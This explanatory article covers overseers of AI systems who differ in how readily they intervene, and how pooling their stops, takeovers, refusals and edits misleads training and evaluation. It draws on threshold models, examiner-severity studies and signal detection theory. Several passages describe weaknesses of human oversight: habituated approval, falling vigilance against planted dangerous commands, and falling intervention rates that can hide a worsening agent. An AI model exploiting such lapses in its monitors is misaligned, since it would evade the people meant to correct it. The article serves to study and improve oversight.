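# Overseers with different intervention thresholds and how to pool their corrections

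## Interventions, thresholds and a running example

People often supervise AI systems as they work. A safety driver sits in a self-driving car, an operator watches a robot fold laundry, and a programmer checks what a coding assistant is about to do. These supervisors can stop the system, override it or correct its output, and developers keep records of these interventions to help train the next version of the system and judge how well the current one behaves. But the records come from many people, who differ in how soon they step in. A nervous driver takes the wheel when the car drifts a little in its lane, while a calm one waits until a collision looks likely. A developer who pools both drivers' records and counts every takeover against the car will rate the nervous driver's car as worse, even if the two cars drove identically.

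An overseer is a person who watches an AI system act and can stop, override, refuse or correct it. Any such act is an intervention. A case is one action or stretch of behaviour on which an overseer could intervene, whether or not anyone does. Pooling means combining several overseers' interventions into one signal for training or evaluation. Pooling is risky because every intervention depends on both what the system did and who was watching, and a count of interventions does not separate the two.

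### What intervention data look like

The emergency stop is the simplest kind of intervention. A person watches a machine and presses a button when something bad happens, which ends the run. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies such stops using a simulated lunar lander and a simulated overseer that halts any descent that is too fast near the ground. At each moment of the flight, the overseer either stops the lander or lets it continue. The developer learns from a stop that the behaviour should not have continued, but not what the lander should have done instead. The lander can avoid every stop by landing gently or by never going near the ground.

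In a takeover, the overseer interrupts the system and then does some of the work by hand. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, trained robots at the company Physical Intelligence to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. During some of the runs, an expert could steer the robot's arms remotely to prevent a failure or recover from a mistake. The record of a takeover therefore includes the expert's movements as well as the decision to intervene. The correction may start earlier in the run than the moment when the operator decided to intervene. In the method of *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), an operator who judges that the robot is about to fail or breach a safety boundary can send it back to any point in the previous five seconds and begin the correction there, before the error has grown.

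Refused permission requests come mostly from software agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can show its user a command before running it, and the user approves or refuses. This overseer judges a proposal, whereas someone watching a robot often has to guess what it will do next. Users refuse 3% of these requests but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Since August 2026, an automated check has replaced most permission prompts by default on several of the company's subscription plans, so human refusals should become rarer there.

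Finally, an overseer can edit the output. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) consider a writing assistant that drafts an e-mail from a short description. The user then edits the draft until it is acceptable. The record consists of the original draft and the final version, and if the user changed nothing, Misra and colleagues call this an empty edit. Unlike presses of a stop button, edits vary in size, from a changed comma to a complete rewrite.

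For many purposes, though, one can reduce all of these to a case, an overseer, and a yes or no. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) do this for web browsing in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. They had 20 people each work through 20 tasks with a browsing agent and recorded where the person paused or overrode it. Their formal description has a variable at every step that equals 1 if the person intervenes and 0 if not.

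### How interventions enter training and evaluation

In training, an intervention can serve as a penalty. In reinforcement learning, a system adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) sets that reward to −1 for the action just before an overseer steps in and to 0 otherwise, so the system learns to avoid actions that lead to interventions. Luo and colleagues reason that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash has spotted real trouble, but the car should not learn to drive by copying that response. Other developers treat the correction as an action to imitate. Amin and colleagues labelled everything the expert did during a takeover as good, which they call reasonable if experts always correct well, and used a separately trained model to decide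 which of the robot's own actions deserved the same label. Interventions can also supply the labels for a reward model, a second model that learns to predict how people would judge a piece of behaviour and then scores the system during training. One edited e-mail can serve several of these purposes. Misra and colleagues explain that a developer can train the assistant to write the edited text, train it to prefer the edited text to the original, or treat the changes as a penalty and fit a model that predicts the penalty for future drafts.

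Some companies already do this kind of pooling continuously. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor collects users' responses to its coding agent, Composer, aggregates them into reward signals and releases a retrained version as often as every five hours.

Developers mostly evaluate systems by counting interventions. Guo and colleagues define a user's intervention frequency as the number of interventions divided by the total number of actions, the human's and the agent's together. A takeover that lasts ten steps counts as one intervention, so they also report the ratio of human steps to agent steps. For vehicles, the natural denominator is distance. Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report each year how often the safety driver took control because of a technical failure or some other concern.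 The latest reports, in California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), cover more than nine million miles. The department warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies", although anyone can use them to rank companies by takeovers per mile. It had also proposed replacing them with other measures, including hard braking and traffic violations, before California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced a wider overhaul in April. Even for a single system, fewer interventions are no sign of progress if failures increase at the same time, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out.

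### The threshold model

In a simple model, an overseer forms an impression of how bad a case is and steps in if that impression passes a personal limit. The true badness of the case is its seriousness, s, which lies on a scale common to all cases. Nobody can observe s directly. The personal limit of overseer j is the intervention threshold cⱼ, the level of perceived seriousness at which that overseer steps in.

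Impressions are not exact. The model therefore says that overseer j perceives s plus a random error, drawn afresh for each case from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σⱼ. The standard deviation measures the typical size of the error. Overseer j intervenes when s plus the error exceeds cⱼ, which is to say when the error exceeds cⱼ − s. Dividing by σⱼ puts the error on a standard scale, and because the bell curve is symmetric, the probability comes out as

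P(overseer j intervenes) = Φ((s − cⱼ) / σⱼ).

The function Φ (phi), which any statistics program can compute, gives the share of a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that lies below a number z. Half of the distribution lies below its mean, so Φ(0) is 0.5. Φ(1) is about 0.84, Φ(2) about 0.98, and Φ(−1) about 0.16.

When the seriousness of a case equals the threshold, the probability of intervention is exactly one half, however noisy the overseer. The noise σⱼ determines how steeply the probability rises around that point. With very little noise, the overseer almost always intervenes above the threshold and almost never below it. With a lot of noise, the overseer intervenes in many mild cases and misses many grave ones. In the model, a smaller σⱼ therefore means better discernment, which is how well an overseer tells bad cases from acceptable ones,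 whatever the threshold.

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) uses a formula of nearly this shape to predict when a person will take over from a robot. In place of seriousness, it uses how much better the person's own action would be than what they expect the robot to do. The threshold reflects the effort of stepping in. It is high if taking control is laborious, and if taking control takes no effort, the person may intervene continually. In the paper's example, a robot is moving fast towards a jar at the edge of a countertop, and people are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. In the terms used above, the glass makes the case more serious, whereas awkward controls would raise the threshold. A high threshold therefore need not mean a relaxed temperament, since it may just mean that intervening is difficult.

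Researchers who simulate overseers have to choose an intervention threshold. In one strategy from Luo and colleagues, the simulated expert compares the robot's action with its own. If the robot's action is worse by more than a set margin, the expert intervenes with a probability such as 95%. With a small margin, the expert objects to slight flaws. Pronovost and colleagues use a similar margin and vary it between experiments. With real overseers, researchers can't set the margin, and it is usually unknown.

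### Three overseers

Suppose the seriousness of a system's cases follows the standard normal distribution. The average case is at 0, about two thirds of cases lie between −1 and 1, and roughly one case in 44 lies above 2. The border between acceptable and harmful behaviour could lie anywhere on this scale, not necessarily at 0.

Three people oversee this system. The strict overseer has a threshold of 0, the middling overseer a threshold of 1 and the lenient overseer a threshold of 2. If all three watch the same 1,000 cases and perceive seriousness without error, the strict overseer intervenes on about 500, the middling overseer on 159 and the lenient overseer on 23. All three intervene on the 23 worst cases and leave the 500 mildest alone, but they disagree about the other 477. Judged by its intervention rate, the system looks about 22 times worse in the strict overseer's records than in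 the lenient overseer's, although both sets of records cover the same behavior.

Suppose each overseer's judgment has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a case has a seriousness of 1.2. The case might be a coding agent about to delete a folder that probably has a backup. The formula gives the strict overseer a chance of intervening of Φ(1.2 / 0.5) = Φ(2.4), or 99%. The chance is Φ(0.4), or 66%, for the middling overseer and Φ(−1.6), or 5%, for the lenient overseer.

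| Overseer | Threshold | Share of all cases stopped, no noise | Share of all cases stopped, noise of 0.5 | Chance of stopping the case at 1.2, noise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| Middling | 1 | 15.9% | 18.6% | 66% |
| Lenient | 2 | 2.3% | 3.7% | 5% |

Noise slightly raises the overall intervention rates of the middling and lenient overseers. More cases lie just below their thresholds than just above, so errors cause more interventions than they prevent. The strict overseer's threshold is in the middle of the distribution, where the two kinds of error balance.

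The comparison is fair only because all three watched the same cases. In practice, overseers work different shifts and tasks, so each has their own case mix, the distribution of seriousness among the cases they see. Suppose the lenient overseer works nights, when the system handles riskier jobs and the average seriousness is 1 instead of 0. Without noise, the lenient overseer intervenes on 15.9% of cases, the same rate as the middling overseer on ordinary work. Someone who had only these two rates would think the two overseers were equally strict.

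### Severity, a word from examiners

Severity is how readily an overseer generally intervenes, compared with other overseers on the same cases, and leniency is its opposite. A more severe overseer has a lower threshold. Only differences between overseers matter here, so we can set the middling overseer's severity to 0, which makes the strict overseer's +1 and the lenient overseer's −1. We use "severity" only for this property of overseers, and call how bad a harm is its "seriousness", which is a property of the case.

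This usage comes from educational testing, where different examiners have long marked different candidates' essays, spoken interviews and clinical exams. Thomas Eckes's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a Council of Europe guide for language examiners, describes a severity effect as ratings that are consistently harsher or more lenient than those of other raters or than benchmark ratings. A candidate's mark depends on the rater as well as on the writing and the difficulty of the task. In the German test that Eckes uses as an example, 18 raters shared 307 essays and two of them normally marked each one, so a candidate could get harsh or lenient raters by chance. Such marks affect university places and careers, so testing specialists had good reason to work on the problem. They developed rater models, which are statistical models that estimate the quality of what is judged and the habits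 of the judges together. The kind that Eckes explains was first fully set out in 1989.

The exam example carries over fairly directly to AI oversight, with an essay corresponding to a case, an examiner to an overseer and a low mark to an intervention. But an exam board normally plans who will mark which essays, while a company that collects stops, takeovers and edits from whoever was on duty often has no such plan.

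## Severity: how strict an overseer is, and whether that stays the same

If the middling overseer, with a threshold of 1, is again the reference point, the severity of overseer j is the distance by which j's threshold falls below 1:

severity of overseer j = 1 − cⱼ.

This definition doesn't mention the AI system or its cases. But developers rarely know an overseer's threshold. They usually have an intervention rate, the share of cases in which the overseer stepped in, and that rate also depends on what the overseer was watching.

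### Severity and the intervention rate

Suppose the developer also runs a worse agent, whose cases have an average seriousness of 1 instead of 0, with the same spread as before. If the middling overseer perceives seriousness without error, it intervenes on 50% of this agent's cases, because half of them lie above its threshold. The strict overseer intervenes on the same share of the ordinary agent's cases. A developer might wrongly conclude from these two rates that the agents are equally good or that the overseers are equally strict.

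More generally, if the cases have an average seriousness of μ (mu) and a standard deviation of 1, and the overseer makes no errors,

intervention rate of overseer j = Φ(μ − cⱼ).

The intervention rate depends only on the difference between μ and cⱼ, so it stays the same if the agent gets worse by 1 and the overseer's threshold rises by 1.

| Overseer | Ordinary agent (average 0) | Worse agent (average 1) | Much worse agent (average 2) |
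|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (threshold 0) | 50% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| Middling (threshold 1) | 15.9% | 50% | 84.1% |
| Lenient (threshold 2) | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50% |

An overseer who intervenes on half of all cases could be any of the three. Noise in their judgment would change the percentages, but the intervention rate would still depend only on the difference.

The interventions themselves do differ. The cases the strict overseer stops on the ordinary agent average about 0.8 in seriousness, while those the middling overseer stops on the worse agent average about 1.8. Someone who read both sets would probably notice the difference, but a count of interventions doesn't show it.

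The same difficulty arises in judging examiners. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus and colleagues, 2006) describes an early attempt to identify a harsh examiner, or "hawk", in the clinical exam for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians. Of the 367 candidates whom "Examiner X" had helped to mark, 46.3% passed, compared with 66.0% of the others. Those who reported this in 1974 concluded that X was a hawk. Their conclusion depends on candidates having come to X more or less at random. An examiner of average strictness could have produced the same figures by examining mostly at a centre with weak candidates.

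That assumption is hard to defend for people who use AI agents, because they mostly choose their own tasks. Their mix of cases also changes over time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code from October 2025 to April 2026. Over those seven months, the share of sessions that people spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent running and configuring software rose from 14% to 21%. The estimated market value of the average session's work rose by 27%. A user whose threshold stayed the same would probably have intervened at a different rate in April than in October, because the agent was doing different work.

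### How much overseers differ

Guo and colleagues designed their study of web browsing so that participants could be compared. Each participant worked through 20 tasks. Ten were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and participants chose the other ten themselves. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 runs, all with the same agent.

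For each participant, Guo and colleagues calculated four measures. Two of them are the intervention frequency and the ratio of human steps to agent steps. The third is how far into a run the person's own steps came on average, and the fourth is the handback rate, which is the share of interventions after which the agent got to act again. They then sorted the participants with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point lies near the centre of its own cluster. They chose four clusters:

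- **Hands-off** users let the agent work. This group's data contain no interventions at all.
- **Hands-on** users intervened often and did many steps themselves, but regularly gave control back.
- **Collaborative** users intervened selectively and earlier in the run, and consistently gave control back.
- **Takeover** users intervened seldom and usually late, and then tended to finish the task themselves.

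Only the frequency of intervention relates directly to severity. The handback rate describes what people do after they step in, so a Takeover user and a Collaborative user could have the same threshold. The researchers also chose the number of groups, and k-means would have returned three or six instead of four if they had set it to.

The ten shared tasks allow a comparison that holds the task constant, but the four groups don't, because the measures behind them cover all of a person's runs, including those on tasks they chose themselves. This matters because the same people took 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in an average shared task, but only 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in an average task of their own.

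Two people given the same task did not necessarily see the same cases. The agent worked on live websites and could take a different route each time, and an early intervention changed what followed. Participants could also attempt a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so someone who submitted their smoothest run would look more lenient than they were.

Some interventions also reflected personal preferences. Several participants realized only while watching the agent that they wanted something specific, such as a particular brand of toothpaste. If one person rejects a brand that another would accept, the two may have the same threshold but disagree about how bad the agent's choice is.

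Guo and colleagues also trained a separate model for each group except Hands-off to predict when its members would intervene. Each model generally did best on its own group, which suggests that the groups differ. The exception was the Takeover group, whose own model predicted its interventions less well than the Hands-on model did. They attribute this to a shortage of data, since the Takeover group supplied 11 interventions in 131 steps (8%) and the Hands-on group 37 in 296 (12.5%). The difference between these rates could easily be due to chance in samples this small.

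Severity can be measured much more reliably in medical examiners. In PACES, the clinical exam that McManus and colleagues studied, two examiners watch the same candidate examine and talk to the same patients, and they mark the candidate without conferring. If one examiner regularly gives lower marks than the other, the difference can't be due to the candidate or the patient.

McManus and colleagues analysed 142,030 marks that 1,259 examiners gave to 10,145 candidates between 2001 and 2004. They fitted a rater model that estimates candidates' ability, examiners' severity and the difficulty of the stations (the separate parts of the exam) on one scale. The standard deviation was 0.87 for candidates, 0.33 for examiners and 0.10 for stations. Squaring these gives variances, and candidates account for 87% of the total, examiners for 12% and stations for 1%. This total excludes random error in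 individual marks. It also excludes any tendency of an examiner to be harsher at some stations or with some candidates, which the model could not estimate.

When McManus and colleagues adjusted the marks for examiners' severity, the result changed for about 4% of candidates, with 2.6% of all candidates moving from fail to pass and 1.5% from pass to fail. The share would probably be larger if candidates met fewer examiners, because each candidate met ten and the differences between them largely average out. The user of a coding agent is often the only person who judges a given action, so nobody else's judgment offsets that of an unusually strict or lenient user.

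McManus and colleagues also found that severity followed a bell curve, with most examiners near the middle. "Hawks" and "doves" are therefore the ends of a continuous range. The same may be true of people who oversee AI agents. If so, names such as Hands-on and Hands-off describe parts of a range rather than distinct types of person.

### Is severity a stable trait?

A developer can estimate an overseer's severity from last month's records and use the estimate to interpret this month's, but it is of little use if severity changes from week to week.

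McManus and colleagues tested this by splitting the exam sessions into an earlier and a later period and estimating every examiner's severity separately in each. The two estimates came from different candidates and different pairings of examiners. For the 749 examiners who worked in both periods, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.455, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.598 for the 157 busiest examiners, who had each assessed at least 200 candidates, and 0.129 for the 47 who had assessed the fewest.

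An estimate of severity based on few candidates contains a lot of random error, which lowers the correlation even if no examiner changes, so the low figure for the least busy examiners doesn't show that their severity changed. To test stability over a longer gap, McManus and colleagues compared the first three exam sessions with the last three, which were at least a year apart. For examiners who had assessed 100 or more candidates, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.44. McManus and colleagues conclude that severity is stable over a year or two, within the limits of measurement.

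Dividing the correlations by the reliability of the estimates, a standard correction for random error, gives a rough check on this. Reliability is the share of the variation in the estimates that reflects real differences between examiners, and it was about 0.62 in these sessions. The corrected correlation is about 0.65 to 0.7. Severity seems to be a real and lasting characteristic of these examiners, but some of them probably changed.

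McManus and colleagues also advise against telling examiners that they are harsh or lenient in the hope that they will correct themselves. Statisticians can adjust for a fixed tendency, but an examiner who is trying to change becomes harder to predict. This advice makes sense if someone will adjust the marks. If a company pools interventions without adjusting them, it gains nothing from a too-strict overseer staying equally strict over time.

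Psychometricians call a change in a rater's severity over time rater drift. Hung and Wang (2012), in *Leniency of Raters across Time-Points*, examined it using five managers' ratings of 238 workers on four occasions. The managers' severity rose and fell without a predictable pattern, but the same manager was the most severe every time. A person's rank among colleagues may thus be steadier than their exact threshold. However, the managers rated different departments, so the "most severe" manager may just have had the weakest workers. The PACES examiners avoided this case-mix problem because they marked in pairs.

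### Severity that depends on the kind of case

The definition at the start of this section gives each overseer a single number, but people can be strict about some things and relaxed about others. Differential severity is severity that changes with the kind of case, the system or the time. Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior*, a help page for Facets, the program that McManus and colleagues used, recommends several ways to look for it, such as checking for interactions between raters and items. It uses "instability" for leniency that changes from one situation to another.

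Suppose the middling overseer worries about deleted files and has a threshold of 0.5 for them, but 1.5 for requests to outside websites. Suppose both kinds of action have the same distribution of seriousness, with an average of 0. The overseer then stops 31% of deletions and 7% of requests. If four fifths of one agent's actions are deletions and the rest are requests, the overseer stops 26% of its actions. If another agent has the opposite mix, the overseer stops 12%. The first agent looks more than twice as bad, although both agents' actions are equally serious on average. Knowing the overseer's average threshold, which is still 1, would not help the developer spot this.

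Claude Code's users may show something similar, since they refuse 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission requests. In the threshold model, these rates put the average plan 0.28 below the threshold and the average request 1.88 below it, a difference of 1.6. This may reflect a difference in case mix, with plans being worse than individual commands, most of which are routine. Users may also have a lower threshold for plans, perhaps because it is easier to change course before the work has begun. Refusing a plan may also be a way of asking for a revision.

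Anthropic suspects that the 97% approval rate reflects habit, with many users clicking through the prompts without reading them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also created a standing rule that automatically approves certain shell commands, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Users aren't asked about actions that such a rule approves, so they can't refuse them, however strict they are.

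Severity can change within a single session. In one experiment, Anthropic planted dangerous commands among ordinary ones. Paid testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

### What happens with experience

In PACES, examiners who had assessed more candidates were slightly more severe (a correlation of 0.08). McManus and colleagues could not tell whether experience makes examiners harsher or harsher examiners volunteer more often.

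The changes among users of coding agents are larger but harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. New users interrupt it in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the point where the agent stops.)

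Experienced users' approvals suggest that they have become more lenient, but their interruptions suggest that they have become stricter. Anthropic argues that these users have changed how they supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work while they watch, and step in when something goes wrong. If so, a person could refuse less and interrupt more without changing their threshold. A developer who recorded only refusals, or only interruptions, might wrongly conclude that the person's strictness had changed.

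Anthropic mentions other explanations for the rise in interruptions. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, and people interrupt more often when the work is more complex. The product's default settings also require new users to approve each action. The comparison is also between accounts with different amounts of use, and people who reach 750 sessions may have supervised the agent differently from the beginning.

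Whether experts interrupt more than novices also depends on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per action. In Anthropic's later study of expertise, a novice's prompt led to about five actions by the agent and an expert's to about twelve. If novices interrupt 5% of turns and experts 9%, then novices interrupt once per 100 actions and experts 0.75 times. This is only an illustration, because one study measured experience by the number of sessions and the other rated people's knowledge of the task at hand.

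Many interruptions aren't objections to what the agent did, either. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user had already received enough help, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves. Interrupting because you have what you need isn't a sign of severity, but a pooled count doesn't distinguish it from stopping a mistake.

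### When bad cases become rare

An overseer's threshold may also change because the agent improves. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other group, this share stayed at half for the first 200 dots and then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgments hardly changed.

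Levari and colleagues then tried to prevent the effect by telling participants in advance that blue dots would become rarer, or by making the drop sudden instead of gradual. They also asked people to be consistent, and offered some of them a chance to win $10 for it. The effect persisted every time, although it was smaller among those who could win money. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer borderline dots blue.

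The task in the last of the seven studies most resembles overseeing an AI system. Participants played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

If overseers of AI agents react in the same way, their thresholds will fall as the agents improve. Suppose the average seriousness of the ordinary agent's cases drops from 0 to −1. With a fixed threshold of 1, the middling overseer's intervention rate would fall from 15.9% to 2.3%. If the threshold fell to 0.5, the rate would fall only to 6.7%. If it fell to 0, the rate would stay at 15.9%, and the developer would see no sign of a substantial improvement.

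Other research points to the opposite effect. People who search X-ray images of luggage for weapons miss more of them when weapons are rare. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) tested whether feedback could explain the contradiction. The main experiment's analysis included 51 people who judged coloured dots online, once with feedback after every answer and once without. Partway through each round, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the earlier study, but with feedback they called fewer of them blue. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed, so the shift was in their threshold for calling a dot blue.

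Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they are saying "blue" less often and compensate for it. People with feedback, they suggest, notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious about saying "blue". The overseer of an AI agent gets only partial feedback. They may soon see the damage from a harmful action they let through, but they may never learn that an action they stopped was harmless. Since Lyu and colleagues gave feedback either on every answer or on none, their results don't show which way such an overseer's threshold would move.

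The evidence for the original effect is also less solid than the seven studies suggest. Most of the samples were small, and the participants in the dot studies were all Harvard students. Lyu and colleagues again found the effect without feedback, but Levari was a co-author. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, the effect appeared only among people who had not just completed the round with feedback. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, collects requests for replications on a web page. The researcher Lukas Roeseler wrote there in March 2026 that he had reproduced the first study's results from the original data, but that a student he supervised had failed to replicate the study with new participants online.

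### Reading a falling intervention rate

An intervention rate can fall because the agent has got better, because the overseer has become laxer, or both, so a fall that developers welcome may not mean that the system is improving. Suppose the middling overseer's rate drops from 15.9% to 6.7%. In the threshold model, the average case was 1 below the threshold and is now 1.5 below it. Any of the following changes would produce this drop.

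| What happened | Average seriousness of cases | Overseer's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The agent improved | 0 → −0.5 | 1 → 1 |
| The overseer became laxer | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1.5 |
| Both, in equal parts | 0 → −0.25 | 1 → 1.25 |
| The agent improved a lot and the overseer became stricter | 0 → −1 | 1 → 0.5 |
| The agent got worse and the overseer became much laxer | 0 → 0.5 | 1 → 2 |

The case in the last row is the dangerous one, because the developer would see fewer interventions and might give the agent more freedom just as it was getting worse. An easier mix of cases would also lower the average seriousness, even if the agent hadn't improved. Some rater models let severity vary over time, but they need more information than one overseer's changing intervention rate.

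At Anthropic, for example, the average number of human interventions in a staff member's Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the staff's most difficult tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it likely that the agent improved, since a laxer overseer would not by itself make difficult tasks succeed. But the figures are also consistent with the staff becoming more trusting and letting small mistakes pass, which would have reduced interventions by more than the agent's improvement alone.

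## Strictness and discernment: two reasons why overseers intervene at different rates

An overseer may rarely intervene because they have a high threshold, because their cases are easy, or because they are bad at noticing trouble. Suppose a coding agent asks to run a command that will delete a customer database, and the user approves it. The user may have thought the deletion acceptable, or may not have realised what the command would do. The log contains the same approval either way, but a stricter policy might help with the first user, while the second needs training or a clearer display.

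Signal detection theory separates strictness from discernment. It grew out of work on radar in the 1940s and 1950s, and researchers have since applied it to juries, medical diagnosis and factory inspection. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI systems for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

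Suppose for now that every case is either bad or acceptable, where a bad case is one that a well-informed person would want stopped. The overseer can intervene or not in either kind of case, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Overseer intervenes | Overseer does not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Bad case | Hit | Miss |
| Acceptable case | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of bad cases in which the overseer intervenes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases in which the overseer does so. The overall intervention rate is an average of the two, weighted by how common bad and acceptable cases are.

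The overseer doesn't know whether a case is acceptable or bad and has only an impression of how serious it is. Some harmless commands look alarming, and some disastrous ones look routine. The theory therefore uses one bell curve for the impressions that acceptable cases make and another for those that bad cases make. Bad cases look worse on average, but the curves overlap, so any threshold will produce some mistakes.

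We can set the scale so that impressions of acceptable cases have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the simplest version, impressions of bad cases have the same spread and a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and it measures discernment. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the overseer might as well toss a coin. Noise in the overseer's perception widens both curves, which makes them overlap more and lowers d′. The two rates are

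hit rate = Φ(d′ − threshold)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−threshold).

Suppose the strict, middling and lenient overseers keep their thresholds of 0, 1 and 2, and each has a d′ of 2. One afternoon the middling overseer is distracted, so their d′ drops to 1 while their threshold stays at 1.

| Overseer | d′ | Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 0 | 97.7% | 50% |
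| Middling | 2 | 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| Lenient | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2.3% |
| Middling, distracted | 1 | 1 | 50% | 15.9% |

The lenient overseer and the distracted one both miss half of the bad cases, so they cannot be told apart by hit rate alone. However, the distracted overseer stops about seven times as many acceptable cases as the lenient one.

### One curve for each level of discernment

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The strict, middling and lenient overseers all lie on the curve for a d′ of 2. An overseer who becomes stricter moves up the curve, with more hits and more false alarms. The distracted overseer is on a lower curve, and no change of threshold would get them back to the higher one. An overseer needs better discernment to catch more bad cases while stopping fewer acceptable ones.

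The area under the curve is another measure of discernment. It is the chance that an overseer shown one bad case and one acceptable case will judge the bad one worse. It is 0.5 for an overseer who guesses and 1 for one who is never wrong. It is about 0.76 when d′ is 1 and about 0.92 when d′ is 2.

With both rates in hand, a developer can also work backwards. Z is the reverse of Φ, so that Z(0.841) is 1 and Z(0.5) is 0. Then

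d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)].

The second quantity, c, is the usual measure of the threshold, which psychologists call the criterion. Unlike the thresholds cⱼ used so far, it is measured from the point halfway between the two curves. It is −1 for the strict overseer, 0 for the middling one and +1 for the lenient one. In this example, c equals each overseer's severity with the sign reversed.

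Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures on 290 people who judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked without help, others got recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and one group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But people who got recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, with a c 0.19 to 0.34 lower than in the group without help. Those who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge had no effect on c.

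Word puzzles are very different from supervising an agent, and each person judged only 20 sets, half of them as training. But if the result carries over, two equally strict people could end up with different thresholds because their employers gave them different screens, and comparing their accuracy would not reveal this.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain that d′ is independent of the threshold only if both curves are normal and have the same spread. They consider equal spread especially doubtful, and it can't be tested with yes-or-no answers such as records of stops and refusals. It is doubtful for overseers' cases too, since bad cases plausibly vary more than acceptable ones. Overseers could instead rate how bad each case looks, say from 1 to 6, so that each boundary between adjacent ratings acts as a separate threshold and gives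 five points on a person's ROC curve instead of one.

### The best threshold depends on costs and discernment

So far we have taken the overseers' thresholds as given. A sensible overseer would choose a threshold by weighing the harm of missing a problem against the nuisance of a false alarm. The resulting threshold also depends on how well the overseer can tell which cases need intervention.

Let p be the share of cases that are bad. For any impression, the likelihood ratio is the height of the curve for bad cases divided by the height of the curve for acceptable ones. A ratio of 5 means that a bad case is five times as likely as an acceptable case to look like this. Before looking, the odds that a case is bad are p / (1 − p). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio:

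odds that the case is bad = (p / (1 − p)) × likelihood ratio.

If the overseer lets the case go, they risk the cost of a miss. If they intervene, they risk the cost of a false alarm. Intervening is cheaper on average when the odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging gives the rule: intervene when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

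The overseer should demand stronger evidence when bad cases are rare, and weaker evidence when misses are expensive.

Suppose one case in ten is bad and a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm. The right-hand side is 9 × 1/3, so the overseer should intervene when the likelihood ratio exceeds 3. Now take two overseers who both accept these costs, one with a d′ of 2 and the other with a d′ of 1. For bell curves of equal spread, the best threshold is

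d′ / 2 + ln(3) / d′,

where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives 1.55 for the more discerning overseer and 1.60 for the less discerning one. The thresholds are almost the same, and so are the false-alarm rates, at about 6%. But the first overseer catches 67% of the bad cases and the second catches 27%. They intervene on about 12% and 8% of all cases.

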